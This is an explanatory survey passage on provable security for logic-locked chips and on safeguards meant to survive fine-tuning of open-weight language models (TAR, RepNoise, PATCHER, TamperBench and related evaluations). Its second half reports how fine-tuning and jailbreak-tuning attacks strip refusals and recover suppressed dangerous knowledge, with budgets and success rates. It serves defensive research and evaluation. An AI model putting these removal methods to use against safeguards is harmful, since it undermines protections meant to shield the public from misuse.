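For the three-input circuit, a table with eight entries would do. The designer loads it with the outputs for the inputs 000 to 111 in order, 01110100, which serve as the key. The same netlist could compute any of the 256 functions of three bits, and the foundry learns only the number of inputs and outputs. A simulator needs no help to reproduce this netlist. The same holds for any universal circuit once the simulator knows the number of inputs, outputs and gates, so the proof takes only a few lines and holds against attackers with unlimited computing power. (The published theorem states this for any permitted leakage, although its proof assumes that the lock reveals the circuit's size. Beerel and colleagues later corrected a mismatch between the theorem and its proof.)

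A table doubles in size with every additional input, so larger universal circuits simulate the original circuit gate by gate instead. In 1976 Leslie Valiant found a way to build a universal circuit whose size is proportional to $s \log s$ for an original circuit of $s$ gates. It has one programmable gate for every input and gate of the original, and each programmable gate can compute any of the 16 functions of two bits. A network of switches connects these gates so that any gate can send its output to any later one without two signals sharing a wire. Valiant builds the network for $z$ gates from two networks of about half that size, plus a number of switches proportional to $z$. The smaller networks are built the same way, through about $\log_2 z$ levels. Each level adds a similar number of switches, so the total is proportional to $z \log z$.

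A universal circuit that can run any circuit of $s$ gates needs at least about $s \log_2 s$ gates itself. Each of the $s$ gates may take its input from any of about $s$ places, so there are at least $s^s$ different circuits, and the key needs at least $s \log_2 s$ bits to tell them apart. For a circuit of about a million ($2^{20}$) gates, the key has at least 21 million bits. Every key bit is an input to the universal circuit, and a circuit of two-input gates needs about as many gates as it has inputs.

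Masserova and colleagues looked for a cheaper way to manufacture this. An FPGA is a chip whose logic blocks and wiring the owner configures after manufacture, and designers can embed a small one in an ordinary chip. Others had already proposed hiding the sensitive part of a design in such a block. FPGAs need far more area and power than ordinary logic and are three to four times slower. They also aren't necessarily universal circuits. A universal circuit for $s$ gates must have size at least on the order of $s \log s$, but an FPGA block with room for $s$ gates has size proportional to $s$, so some circuits of $s$ gates won't fit. Which ones fit depends on the wiring, and the proof no longer applies.

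They proved that a large enough FPGA does work. One of their layouts gives every input and gate its own column and needs $(n+s)^2$ logic blocks for $n$ inputs and $s$ gates, or fewer if more wires run between the blocks. A circuit whose inputs and gates total 1,000 would need a million blocks, or 100,000 with 20 wires in each channel.

In simulated designs, this layout used energy more efficiently than Valiant's circuit built directly from gates, and its advantage grew with circuit size. On adders and comparators, it narrowed the gap with an ordinary embedded FPGA, which has no security proof. Programmability still added a large overhead to the unlocked circuit in every version. Masserova and colleagues expect designers to lock only a small, sensitive part of a chip, which would reduce the overhead for the whole chip.

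### Shorter keys and permitted leaks

A key of 21 million bits may not fit in a chip's protected memory. Masserova and colleagues suggest encrypting the program with a standard cipher such as AES and building the encrypted version into the netlist. The chip then decrypts the program itself, so the key is only the cipher's key, perhaps 128 bits, but the lock is only as secure as the cipher.

Beerel and colleagues proved that every lock with a shorter key depends on something of this kind. If the key has slightly fewer than $s \log_2 s$ bits, a given netlist can't be set to compute every circuit of size $s$. An attacker with unlimited computing power could try every key, see which of the two known circuits the netlist can compute, and win the game much of the time. The lock can therefore be secure only if this search is infeasible. Locking is then easy to do and infeasible to reverse, which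 makes it a one-way function. Most of cryptography relies on one-way functions, but nobody has proved that they exist.

Beerel and colleagues doubt that any of the earlier locks they knew of would pass, because none used a cryptographic assumption and nearly all had short keys. They add that the designer's locking software has to perform the cryptographic operations but the chip itself might not, so cheaper designs may be possible.

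A designer can also shorten the key by revealing how the gates are connected. Most of a universal circuit's key bits hide this wiring. If the wiring is public, the circuit needs no switching network, and four key bits per gate are enough to hide which of the 16 possible functions each gate computes. A million gates would then need about 4 million key bits instead of 21 million.

Watanabe, Asano and colleagues (2025) took this approach in *PSYLOCKE*, proving their lock secure even if the attacker knows the circuit's topology (its pattern of connections). On standard benchmark circuits, the lock's combined overhead in area, power and delay was an order of magnitude lower than that of an existing provably secure lock at the same security level.

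The value of such a proof depends on what an attacker can do with the permitted information. The c432 circuit with 32 lookup tables also had public wiring and hidden gate functions, and the SAT attack broke it quickly. A simulator that knows the wiring and can query the chip could run the same attack, so under the simulation definition the attack isn't a failure of the lock. Watanabe and colleagues therefore also define resilience against specific attacks and calculate how much the leakage helps each one.

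### Functions that no lock can hide

Even with the smallest possible leakage, these definitions guarantee only that the netlist adds nothing to what queries reveal. A lock can therefore meet them and still protect nothing, if queries reveal the whole function. For example, the eight-entry table hides the three-input function perfectly from the foundry, but anyone who buys a chip can recover the function by trying all eight inputs.

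Having many inputs doesn't always protect a circuit. Chhotaray and Shrimpton list further kinds of functions that no lock can hide from someone with a chip. These include functions that a short series of yes-or-no checks on the input can compute, and functions with few significant Fourier components, meaning they are sums of a few simple patterns. Learning theorists have efficient methods for recovering both kinds from queries. At the other extreme, a well-designed cipher with a secret key looks random to anyone who queries it. Most useful circuits lie in between, and nobody has a general way to tell how hard a given one is to learn.

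Querying a chip gives enough information to approximately identify almost any circuit of moderate size. For example, a circuit with 100 inputs and 1,000 two-input gates takes about 24,000 bits to describe. After 1.7 million random queries, which an attacker could make in seconds, it is overwhelmingly likely that every circuit of this size that fits all the answers is right on at least 99% of inputs. The obstacle is finding a circuit that fits among roughly $2^{24{,}000}$ candidates, which is a task for a SAT solver. A universal circuit's protection against someone with a chip therefore depends on solvers being slow, even though its security proof does not. If solvers were fast enough, the proof would still be correct, but the attacker could learn the function without the netlist.

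### Why program obfuscation is harder

The universal circuit is possible because a key is withheld. Cryptographers have studied program obfuscation for longer, using the same kind of simulation definition, but obfuscation has no key to withhold. An obfuscated program must run correctly for anyone who has it, while revealing nothing beyond its inputs and outputs.

Beerel and colleagues point to a 2001 paper by Barak, Goldreich and others, who proved that no method can scramble every program so that its code reveals no more than queries to it would. They constructed programs that output a secret when given any working copy of their own code. Someone who can only send queries has no such copy and can't get the secret, but anyone who holds the program, however scrambled, has one. The proof doesn't apply to locks, because a locked netlist without its key is not a working copy.

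Masserova and colleagues likewise call obfuscation the more stringent setting. An open-weight model that works for everyone who downloads it is closer to an obfuscated program than to a locked chip, because its users have everything needed to run it.

### Which claims depend on slow solvers

Shamsi and Jin distinguish two reasons why an attacker with a chip may fail to find its key. A lock has query hardness if the attacker needs answers to an enormous number of queries, though each answer is easy to use, as with SARLock. A lock has algebraic hardness if a few answers determine the key but the resulting equations are too hard to solve. A cipher can have only algebraic hardness, because its outputs look random, so a number of queries proportional to the key length is enough to rule out every wrong key.

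In October 2026, researchers had to reconsider how hard such equations are. The Exponential Time Hypothesis had held that the time needed to solve 3-SAT, the version of satisfiability in which each condition involves three variables, grows exponentially with the number of variables $n$. OpenAI announced a refutation on 26 October, and Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) followed a day later. The notation $2^{o(n)}$ means that the exponent grows more slowly than $n$. Anthropic's algorithm also counts the solutions, and its proof has a version that a computer can check.

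A smaller exponent can still be enormous. For example, a running time of $2^{n/\log_2 n}$ would satisfy the description, but it amounts to about $2^{50{,}000}$ steps for a million variables. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm just tries every possibility on any formula with fewer than $2^{131{,}071}$ variables and clauses. The observable universe has about $2^{266}$ atoms, and the formula for a locked chip with a million gates has a few million variables. The algorithm will therefore not open any chip, and attackers will keep using ordinary solvers, which were already fast on most locks.

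The refutation does affect what designers can claim. They can no longer base a minimum solving time on the hypothesis, and any lower bound derived from it has lost its support. How much a lock would suffer from faster solvers depends on its source of security:

| Security claim | Why it holds | Would faster solvers weaken it? |
|---|---|---|
| Query counts for SARLock and Anti-SAT | Each answer rules out very few keys | No |
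| Meerkat, attacker without a chip | Every key explains the netlist equally well | No |
| Universal circuit, attacker without a chip | The netlist doesn't depend on the secret circuit | No |
| Universal circuit, attacker with a chip | Finding a circuit that fits the answers takes too long | Yes |
| Universal circuit with an encrypted program | Nobody can break the cipher | Yes, if they could break the cipher |
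| Multipliers, switching networks and cipher blocks | The solver takes too long on each round | Yes |

One-way functions could still exist despite the refutation, because a running time of $2^{o(n)}$ can still grow faster than any polynomial. Ciphers are also better tested than the structures that lock designers invent to slow solvers down. AES has no proof of security either, but practical ciphers have survived attack for decades, which Beerel and colleagues credit partly to a precise definition of what a cipher should achieve.

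### An attacker who opens the chip

All of these definitions assume that an attacker can only give the working chip inputs and observe its outputs. A foundry is unusually well placed to look inside, because it has equipment for measuring signals in finished chips, which it needs for tracing manufacturing faults, and it knows from the layout where the key goes. The key is also an easy target because the same bits must stay in the same places for as long as the locked circuit runs, whereas a device that encrypts a message can erase the cipher key from its registers afterwards.

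If all chips share one key, reading it from a single activated chip exposes the whole design. This is also true of a universal circuit, although a foundry would have to read millions of bits instead of a few hundred. If the program is encrypted, the foundry only has to read the bits of the cipher key.

EPIC's activation messages don't reliably prevent such a foundry from overproducing chips either. They rely on each chip generating its own random keys. Foundries routinely make small repairs to the masks they use to print chips, and a similarly small change could make the supposedly random values constant, so that every surplus chip accepts the same message. Such a change costs much less than a new set of masks.

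Beerel and colleagues answer critics who conclude from such attacks that logic locking can "never be secure". They argue that protecting a chip against physical measurement is a separate problem, which designers can solve with additional layers. Definitions of secure encryption also leave out physical attacks, which has helped cryptographers tackle one problem at a time. Shamsi and Jin agree that the problem lies outside the design of locks, because an attacker who can measure even one freely chosen point in the circuit can read the key bit by bit, however the logic is arranged. The designer then needs physical shielding, which the proofs do not guarantee will work.

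The comparison with encryption also has a weak point, because people who encrypt a message usually control the device that holds the key, whereas the suspected attacker manufactures the chip that holds a lock's key. Chhotaray and Shrimpton consider a foundry that adds a hardware Trojan, a hidden circuit that outputs the key when it receives a particular input. The chip looks normal, so the designer loads the key into it, and the foundry then buys the chip back and enters that input. Chhotaray and Shrimpton know of no remotely practical lock that withstands this attack. Their proof assumes that the foundry builds exactly the circuit it receives, as do the proofs by Beerel and colleagues and by Masserova and colleagues.

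## Safeguards trained to survive fine-tuning

Fine-tuning often removes an open-weight model's trained refusals in a handful of steps (small updates to the weights). Since 2023, researchers have tried to train safeguards that last longer. Nobody has proved that such a safeguard must hold, so the evidence comes from tests, in which outside groups have usually found much less resistance than the inventors did.

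### Attackers, budgets and measures

A claim of tamper resistance has to specify a class of attackers, their budget, a measure of harm and a measure of usefulness. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) specifies all four. It covers attackers who have the weights and fine-tune them, but not those who use jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's refusals. It gives 500 steps of fine-tuning as an example of a reasonable budget. It also excludes anyone who could pay for a significant fraction of the model's original training, because they could train a model without safeguards.

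Researchers measure harm by how many questions on dangerous subjects the model answers correctly, or by how many harmful requests it carries out. They measure usefulness by its accuracy on ordinary questions or the quality of its conversation. Usefulness has to be measured because overwriting the weights with random numbers would give perfect resistance but leave the model useless.

By their definition, a safeguard is tamper-resistant if the model stays safe after a broad range of strong attacks. The definition doesn't specify how broad or how strong. An attacker could fine-tune for 500 steps or for a significant fraction of the original training, which is far longer, and no number of failed attacks shows that the range tested was broad enough.

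Later work also requires the attacker to keep the model useful. *TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) counts an attack as successful only if the model keeps most of its general ability, because a model that agrees to everything but can no longer reason may give little practical help with anything harmful. Under this definition, the defender can succeed either by keeping the model from learning harmful behaviour or by making it useless once someone retrains it. Self-destructing models, covered in the next section, take the second approach.

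### How TAR trains against simulated attackers

Tamirisa and colleagues' method, TAR (short for "tampering attack resistance"), repeatedly attacks the model during training and adjusts the original weights so that the next attack will achieve less. It starts from a model that already has an ordinary safeguard. For dangerous knowledge, this first safeguard trains the model so that its internal activations on dangerous text resemble random vectors. Fine-tuning could quickly undo it, so TAR then repeats the following steps several hundred times:

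1. In the inner loop, the training program fine-tunes copies of the current model on dangerous material, as an attacker would. Each simulated attack lasts 64 steps.
2. It measures how unsafe each attacked copy has become and works out which change to the copy's weights would make it safer.
3. It measures how well the original model still predicts ordinary text, and how far its activations on that text have drifted from where they started.
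4. In the outer loop, it adjusts the original model's weights using both results. It then discards the attacked copies.

If $\theta$ stands for the model's weights and $a(\theta)$ for the weights after a simulated attack $a$, drawn from a set $\mathcal{A}$, the developer is trying to solve

$$\min_\theta \; \lambda_{\text{TR}} \, \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \mathcal{A}}\big[L_{\text{TR}}(a(\theta))\big] + \lambda_{\text{retain}} \, L_{\text{retain}}(\theta).$$

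The tamper-resistance loss $L_{\text{TR}}$ is low when the attacked model is still safe, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages it over the simulated attacks. The two $\lambda$s are weights that set the balance between safety and ordinary ability. The term that preserves ordinary ability is

$$L_{\text{retain}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[L_{\text{LM}}(\theta, x) + \lVert h_\theta(x) - h_{\theta_0}(x)\rVert^2\big],$$

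where $x$ is a piece of ordinary text, $L_{\text{LM}}$ is the usual loss for predicting it, $h$ stands for the model's activations, and $\theta_0$ for the weights before this phase began.

An exact solution would have to trace how each original weight affects all 64 steps of the attack, which may not be feasible. TAR instead approximates each attack as a fixed shift of the weights. Suppose a model had a single weight of 5 and the simulated attack moved it to 3. If the attacked model would be safer with a weight slightly above 3, TAR raises the original weight slightly above 5, assuming the attack would again subtract 2. A real attack that starts from the higher weight may subtract more.

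The choice of $L_{\text{TR}}$ also mattered. Earlier work reversed the attacker's loss, training the model to make the attacker's predictions as bad as possible. Tamirisa and colleagues found that a model trained this way resisted an attack strongly for the first few steps and hardly at all after that. For dangerous knowledge, they instead train the attacked model to spread its predictions evenly over all possible next words. This eventually kept the attacker's loss high throughout the simulated attack.

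### What TAR's inventors found

Tamirisa and colleagues applied TAR to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a Meta model with 8 billion weights. They tested the model's dangerous knowledge with WMDP, a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, chemical security and cybersecurity. The questions test related expert knowledge and avoid directly hazardous information. Random guessing would score about 25%.

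The team ran 26 fine-tuning attacks in biosecurity and 24 in each of the other domains. Most lasted 500 steps. The attacks differed in their data, their training settings and whether they changed all the weights or only a small added set. The table shows the percentage of questions the models got right, averaged over the attacks. LLMU and RMU are earlier methods for making a model forget a subject.

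| | Biosecurity | Chemical security | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 70.5 | 47.8 | 46.4 |
| LLMU, after attack | 61.3 | 44.3 | 41.3 |
| RMU, after attack | 64.9 | 46.0 | 42.2 |
| TAR, before attack | 28.1 | 28.4 | 23.6 |
| TAR, after attack | 35.2 | 27.1 | 28.6 |
| Ordinary questions, no safeguard | 67.3 | 68.2 | 68.2 |
| Ordinary questions, TAR | 54.7 | 56.5 | 60.7 |

The attacks restored most of what LLMU and RMU had suppressed, while the TAR models' scores stayed fairly close to guessing. But TAR lowered accuracy on ordinary questions by an average of 10.6 percentage points. In biosecurity the drop was 12.6 points, almost a third of the model's original advantage over guessing.

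The averages include some failures. TAR's resistance varied against attacks that trained only a small set of added weights, and against some training settings outside the range it had simulated. Tamirisa and colleagues thought later work could easily fix this, because they had patched particular weaknesses by simulating the attacks that exploited them. They had also added some attacks to the tests after those attacks broke earlier versions of TAR, so they already knew some of the test attacks when they developed the final version.

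TAR was much less effective at preserving refusals. After five kinds of fine-tuning attack, a model with ordinary refusal training carried out 72.5% of harmful requests on average, compared with 63.9% for the TAR model (61.7% in the paper's text). The TAR model's conversation quality, graded out of ten by another language model, fell from 8.1 to 6.3.

### Noise, bounded changes and generated attacks

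Representation noising (RepNoise), which Rosati and colleagues published in 2024, trains the model to produce activations that look like random noise at every layer when it processes harmful questions and answers, without simulating an attack. This is meant to leave fine-tuning with nothing useful to build on. They reported that after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples, the model still refused more than 90% of harmful test questions, but acknowledged that more aggressive training could defeat the safeguard.

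Other defences train the model to stay safe under any sufficiently small change. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, express this as

$$\max_{\delta \in \Delta} L_{\text{align}}(\theta + \delta) + \lambda L_c(\theta),$$

where $L_{\text{align}}$ is low for a model that is both safe and useful, and $L_c$ is low for one that is useful. The training program looks for the most damaging change $\delta$ within a limited set $\Delta$, then adjusts the weights to reduce the damage. A defence called Vaccine makes such changes to the activations, and one called VAA makes them to the weights. Booster simulates a single step of harmful fine-tuning and penalises the model for how much it learns from that step.

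AntiDote, which Sanyal, Ray and Mandal published in 2025, has two levels like TAR, but a second neural network generates the attacks, so AntiDote doesn't have to run a fresh fine-tuning attack before each update. This network learns to produce harmful "patches" for the model, and the model learns in alternation with it to stay safe with the patches applied. The patches have the form of LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that takes little compute because it trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. They cover only changes that LoRA can make, whereas someone who holds the weights can also retrain all of them. The independent tests described below did not include AntiDote.

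Zloczower and colleagues sorted 15 defences of these kinds, 12 of them published since 2025. Twelve of the 15 are meant to stop the model from learning harmful behaviour, and the other three are meant to make the model useless to anyone who tries to teach it that behaviour. Each defence relies on limiting assumptions about the attacker, such as a maximum size of change or a short simulated attack, but a real attacker can exceed those limits after release.

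### The 2024 re-evaluation of RepNoise and TAR

In December 2024, researchers at Princeton University and Google reported in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei et al., 2024) that modest changes to the original tests could make both RepNoise and TAR fail. They chose these two defences because their inventors had clearly stated whom they were defending against and what would count as failure. RepNoise's inventors had claimed a 90% refusal rate, and TAR's had at first claimed resistance to as many as 5,000 steps of fine-tuning, based on tests with 28 attacks.

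Qi and colleagues repeated the original test of RepNoise with the same model, code, data and settings, except that they shuffled the fine-tuning examples and ran each attack five times. With two of the original training settings, the worst of the five runs left the model almost as harmful as one without the defence. The published result, which came from a single run, lay within the range of the new results, and turning the shuffling off reproduced it. Because attackers can try repeatedly, the worst of several runs is a better guide to security than a single run.

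They then reran three of the original attacks on TAR's publicly released biosecurity model, five times each with the original code, and the defence again failed in some runs. They also got different results for both defences when they used different software for the same training, slightly altered the training settings, or slightly reformatted the test questions. They warn that methods meant to make a model forget often leave the information easy to recover, so a low score on one test doesn't show that the information is gone. They also found side effects on the models' ordinary behaviour that an evaluation can easily miss.

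Qi and colleagues distinguish average-case claims about a safeguard, which concern ordinary users who might remove it by accident, from worst-case claims, which concern anyone determined to remove it. A developer who makes a general worst-case claim for an open-weight model has to test the safeguard against every way of altering the weights, including methods other than fine-tuning, such as deleting some weights.

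Since nobody can do that, they advise developers to make narrower claims and test those thoroughly. They give the example of burglar-resistant safes, where a "TL-15" rating means that the safe has withstood an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes. A buyer can then decide whether that is enough. A comparable claim for a model would specify which kinds of fine-tuning it withstood, for how long, and how many times the testers tried.

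They also acknowledge that these defences may force an attacker to use more resources in some cases, and that later work might improve them. The later version of Tamirisa and colleagues' paper, which cites the re-evaluation and thanks several of its authors for discussions, claims resistance to "hundreds of steps" and reports 26 attacks. Hossain and colleagues cite Casper and colleagues' review for a similar figure across the field. Inventors often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps, but when outside groups test the defences, the best withstand only several hundred.

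### TamperBench

Developers of these safeguards had each used their own attacks and measures, which made the results hard to compare. Hossain and colleagues built TamperBench to run the same tests on every model. They tested 21 models of up to 8 billion weights from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, including five versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other groups had released with a defence already applied.

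Their nine attacks include two kinds of harmless fine-tuning, which represent accidents, six kinds of harmful fine-tuning, and one attack that alters the model's activations while it runs. For each model and attack, they tried 40 training configurations and kept the one that produced the most harmful model without lowering its score on MMLU-Pro, a general test, by more than a tenth. They scored harmfulness from 0 to 1, according to whether the model complied and how specific and convincing its answers were.

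Every model scored above 0.74 after at least one attack. Jailbreak-tuning, which combines harmful fine-tuning with a jailbreak, was usually the most damaging class of attack. Its strongest form averaged 0.84, compared with 0.81 to 0.82 for plain fine-tuning on harmful data. The attack on activations had a comparatively mild effect on the larger models. Harmless fine-tuning also made models more harmful.

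Undefended models with 7 or 8 billion parameters all reached between 0.86 and 0.90. Versions further trained for conversation ended up somewhat less harmful than the base versions among the Qwen3 models, but more harmful among the Llama 3 models. In a smaller set of tests, models with 32 billion and 70 billion parameters were about as easy to tamper with as their 8-billion-parameter relatives, or easier.

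Of the five models with a released defence, TAR lowered the worst-case harmfulness score the most, by 0.12. But even before any attack, its MMLU-Pro accuracy was only about 18%, compared with about 45% for the undefended model. Eight points of that loss came from failing to give answers in the requested format, and the rest from wrong answers. Another defence, CRL, kept the model's general ability and reduced the damage done by harmless fine-tuning from 0.35 to 0.26, but did nothing against deliberate attacks.

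Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences themselves to three models each. Four of them, including Booster, changed average harmfulness after deliberate attacks by at most 0.04 on the two models for which the paper gives this comparison. Two others cut the MMLU-Pro accuracy of Llama models to below 10% and still left their average harmfulness at 0.70 or more. TAR, the seventh defence, lowered average harmfulness from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two.

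The defences did better against a much weaker attack that used few fine-tuning steps and mostly harmless data. When Hossain and colleagues tuned Booster specifically against this attack, harmfulness fell from 0.56 to 0.07 on one model, but only to 0.41 on another. Under the full-strength attack, harmfulness stayed at 0.82 or higher in every case. Such training can therefore help against an attacker who has little harmful data and won't fine-tune for long, which modestly increases the effort a successful attack takes.

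TamperBench measures only refusals, and Tamirisa and colleagues had reported only a small benefit for refusals. Their main claim was about dangerous knowledge, so TamperBench's results don't directly contradict it.

### TamperTest

Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TAMPERTEST*, do measure dangerous knowledge, using the biosecurity questions from WMDP. They test the model every 100 steps during a 500-step attack, because a safeguard that lasts 400 steps is better than one that fails after 50, even if both models end up the same. At each step $t$ they multiply a safety score $S(t)$, the share of dangerous questions the model gets wrong, by a capability score $C(t)$, the share of ordinary questions it gets right. They then add up the products over the whole attack:

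$$\text{TRI} = \int_0^T S(t)\,C(t)\,dt.$$

They call this the tamper resistance integral. The published values lie between 0 and 1, which implies that they also divided by the length of the attack, $T$. Multiplying the scores before adding them up means that a model gets little credit for being safe only when it is useless. The results cover four attacks, all of which fine-tune every weight:

| Rank | Model | Added defence | Score |
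|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Phi-3-Mini | none | 0.358 |
| 2 | Qwen3 1.7B | none | 0.334 |
| 3 | Llama 3 8B | LAT | 0.321 |
| 4 | Llama 3.2 3B | none | 0.320 |
| 5 | Llama 3.1 8B | none | 0.316 |
| 6 | Llama 3 8B | representation rerouting | 0.297 |
| 7 | Qwen3 4B | none | 0.284 |
| 8 | Qwen3 0.6B | none | 0.277 |
| 9 | Gemma 2 2B | none | 0.212 |
| 10 | Llama 3.2 1B | none | 0.194 |
| 11 | Llama 3 8B | TAR | 0.145 |

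Latent adversarial training (LAT) trains the model to withstand disturbances of its activations, and representation rerouting trains it to divert activations associated with harmful content. LAT's lead over the undefended Llama 3.1 model is only 0.005 on tests of 100 questions each, so the difference means little.

The score also mixes tamper resistance with what a model knew to begin with. A model with no safeguard that always got 60% of ordinary questions and 50% of dangerous ones right would score 0.30. A perfect safeguard, which reduced it to guessing on the dangerous questions without affecting its other answers, would raise the score to 0.45. Phi-3-Mini may rank first partly because it never learned much biology. Dahlgren and Muhamed suggest that its carefully selected training data might explain its position, in which case its rank would reflect data filtering more than tamper resistance.

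TAR came last, with a score of 0.161 according to the paper's text, because its model had lost most of its ability. Averaged over the attack, its safety score was 0.917 and its capability score 0.144, meaning that it answered about 8% of the dangerous questions and 14% of the ordinary ones correctly. Random choices among four options would get 25% on both, so the model must often have failed to give a valid answer, which this method counts as safe. Tamirisa and colleagues had measured more than 50% accuracy on ordinary questions. The format problem that Hossain and colleagues found may explain part of the gap, and it shows how strongly a TAR model's apparent safety and usefulness depend on how the questions are asked.

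### What happens when the attacker keeps training

The 2024 re-evaluation varied the details of the attacks, while Zloczower and colleagues varied only how long the attack lasted. Making a defence last for a fixed number of steps isn't enough, because the developer has to choose the defence before release and the attacker chooses the length of training afterwards. Few real attackers could afford 100 steps but not 1,000. Zloczower and colleagues cite standard advice for testing other machine learning defences, which is to increase the number of attack steps until more steps no longer help.

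They applied six defences to four models with 7 or 8 billion weights and attacked each defended model under three training settings, for 72 runs in all. Every run made three passes over the same harmful examples. At 21 points during each run, they measured harmfulness on TamperBench's 0-to-1 scale and usefulness by accuracy on 600 general questions.

In all 72 runs, the model was more harmful at the end than at release, by an average of 0.372. In most runs, harmfulness rose during the first pass, about when it did in the undefended model, so many of the defences barely delayed it. On Llama 3.1, under the most aggressive setting, the six defended models ended between 0.515 and 0.527, compared with 0.528 for the undefended one.

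The result "72 out of 72" sounds more uniform than the data are, because it counts any increase, and the smallest was only 0.022. These four runs from the most aggressive setting show the variety:

| Defence and model | Harmfulness, start to end | Accuracy on general questions, start to end |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccine, Llama 2 | 0.013 to 0.393 | 45% to 54% |
| CTRAP, Zephyr | 0.028 to 0.521 | 57% to 50% |
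| VAA, Qwen3 | peak 0.363, end 0.241 | 46% to 26% |
| VAA, Zephyr | never above 0.069 | 43% to 38% |

The attack on Vaccine made the model harmful and more capable than before. With VAA on Qwen3, the model became moderately harmful but lost nearly all its general ability, so the attacker gained little. VAA on Zephyr is the only case where harmfulness stayed low throughout, with every setting. But that model was already much weaker than the undefended Zephyr, which got 66% of the general questions right, and Zloczower and colleagues can't say whether its harmfulness would stay low with longer training.

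Their explanation is that each defence protects the model only near its released weights or along a short simulated attack, and further training moves the model out of that region. The measurements fit this explanation but don't establish it, because the study measured behaviour and did not map the region. The study also did each run only once, used a single set of harmful examples, and tested six defences that did not include TAR, RepNoise or AntiDote. It is strong evidence that resistance to a fixed amount of training shouldn't be treated as lasting protection, but weaker evidence about any particular defence.

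### Longer simulated attacks

If short simulated attacks give only short-lived protection, a developer can try simulating longer ones. This takes a lot of compute with TAR, which runs a fresh set of attacks for every update of the model. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026), by researchers at Tsinghua University and other institutions, presents PATCHER, a method that needs less compute.

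PATCHER fine-tunes a copy of the model on harmful data for several hundred steps, then subtracts the original weights from the attacked ones. The difference, $\delta$, is a record of where the attack took the model. The defender reuses it for many updates, minimising

$$\alpha\,L(\theta + \delta) + (1 - \alpha)\,L(\theta),$$

where $L$ is low when the model gives safe answers and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the attacked and the released model. In the main experiments, PATCHER runs a 300-step attack, makes 1,000 updates with the result, and does this 15 times. That requires 4,500 attack steps. Running a new 300-step attack before each of the 15,000 updates would take 4.5 million.

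The researchers support the approach with a bound on $\sigma$, the relative error in the direction in which the defender adjusts the weights. For a real attack of $T_{\text{real}}$ steps and a simulated one of $T_{\text{sim}}$ steps, no longer than the real one,

$$\sigma \le \eta\,\big[M_- T_{\text{real}} + M_+ G\,(T_{\text{real}} - T_{\text{sim}})\big] + O(\eta^2),$$

where $\eta$ is the size of each training step and $M_-$, $M_+$ and $G$ are constants that describe how the losses behave. Simulating a longer attack shrinks the second term, which disappears when the two lengths match. The first term grows with the length of the real attack whatever the defender does, so the guarantee gets weaker as the attacker trains for longer. The bound also assumes that the real attacker uses the same harmful data and the same step size as the simulated one.

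In the tests, another language model judged how many harmful requests each attacked model fully carried out. The main attack retrained all the weights on a mixture of mostly harmless and some harmful examples. On a model with 1.5 billion weights, PATCHER reduced the attack's success rate from 56.0% to 18.2% on one set of requests, from 38.8% to 18.1% on another, and from 58.6% to 26.5% on a third, compared with ordinary safety training. The paper states these gains as reductions of 67.5%, 53.4% and 54.8%, which are relative reductions and not percentage points. The method did less well on larger models, as success rates on the first set of requests show:

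| Model | Ordinary safety training | TAR | PATCHER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion weights | 56.0% | 91.2% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 56.2% | 92.4% | 33.1% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 90.7% | 80.8% | 56.4% |

The models come from different families, so size may not be the only reason for the decline. The attack still succeeded more than half the time on the largest model.

The size of the gain also depends heavily on the judge. Under the main judge, the success rate on the smallest model, averaged over the three sets of requests, was about 51% with ordinary safety training and 21% with PATCHER, a relative reduction of about 59%. When the researchers repeated the scoring with four other language models as judges, PATCHER still had the lower success rate, but the reduction was only 22% to 27%. Under one of these judges, the rates were 21.6% for ordinary safety training and 16.9%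 for PATCHER. A student's hand-labelling of a sample agreed reasonably well with the main judge, but the judges differ so much that the headline figures are hard to rely on.

Training with PATCHER took 2.25 times as long as ordinary safety training. A version that runs attack and defence in parallel took 1.55 times as long but used 2.6 times the memory. The defence also made the model harder to adapt for harmless purposes. After LoRA fine-tuning on data that included mathematics problems, the defended model solved 17% to 20% of test problems, compared with about 30% after fine-tuning that changed all the weights.

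The protection held up as the attacker trained for longer on a fixed set of examples, but weakened as the number of examples grew. It also weakened when the attacker's training settings or objective differed from the simulated ones, with attack success rates above 60% in some tests. The researchers suggest simulating more kinds of attack, as TAR does.

PATCHER was most effective when harmful examples made up at most half of the fine-tuning data. A company that lets customers fine-tune its closed model could enforce such a limit by screening their data, but someone who has downloaded the weights can use whatever data they like. Neither TamperBench nor the study of longer training included PATCHER.

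## Models built to fail or to resist learning when retrained

TAR and similar safeguards try to keep a model safe and useful while someone fine-tunes it for harm. Other researchers have given up on keeping it useful and try to make the attacker's result worthless. Some want harmful retraining to ruin the model's general abilities, while others want retraining to be too slow for an attacker to make useful progress.

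### The first self-destructing models

The name comes from Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Destructing Models*. In the version they published in 2023, they cite the leak of Meta's Llama model, which had spread online despite restricted access, as a reason to assume that weights eventually become public. They wanted harmful fine-tuning to cost so much that "an adversary would rather start from scratch". Their yardstick is therefore a model with random weights:

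$$\mathcal{E}^{n}_{\text{data}}(\theta) = \max_{f} M\big(f(\theta, D_n)\big) - \max_{f} M\big(f(\theta^{r}, D_n)\big).$$

Here $D_n$ is a set of $n$ harmful examples, $f$ is a fine-tuning method, $M$ measures performance on the harmful task, and $\theta$ and $\theta^r$ are the released and the random weights. If the result is zero or less, the released weights give the attacker no advantage over random weights. Henderson and colleagues defined a similar measure for the computing time an attacker saves, but left it to later work.

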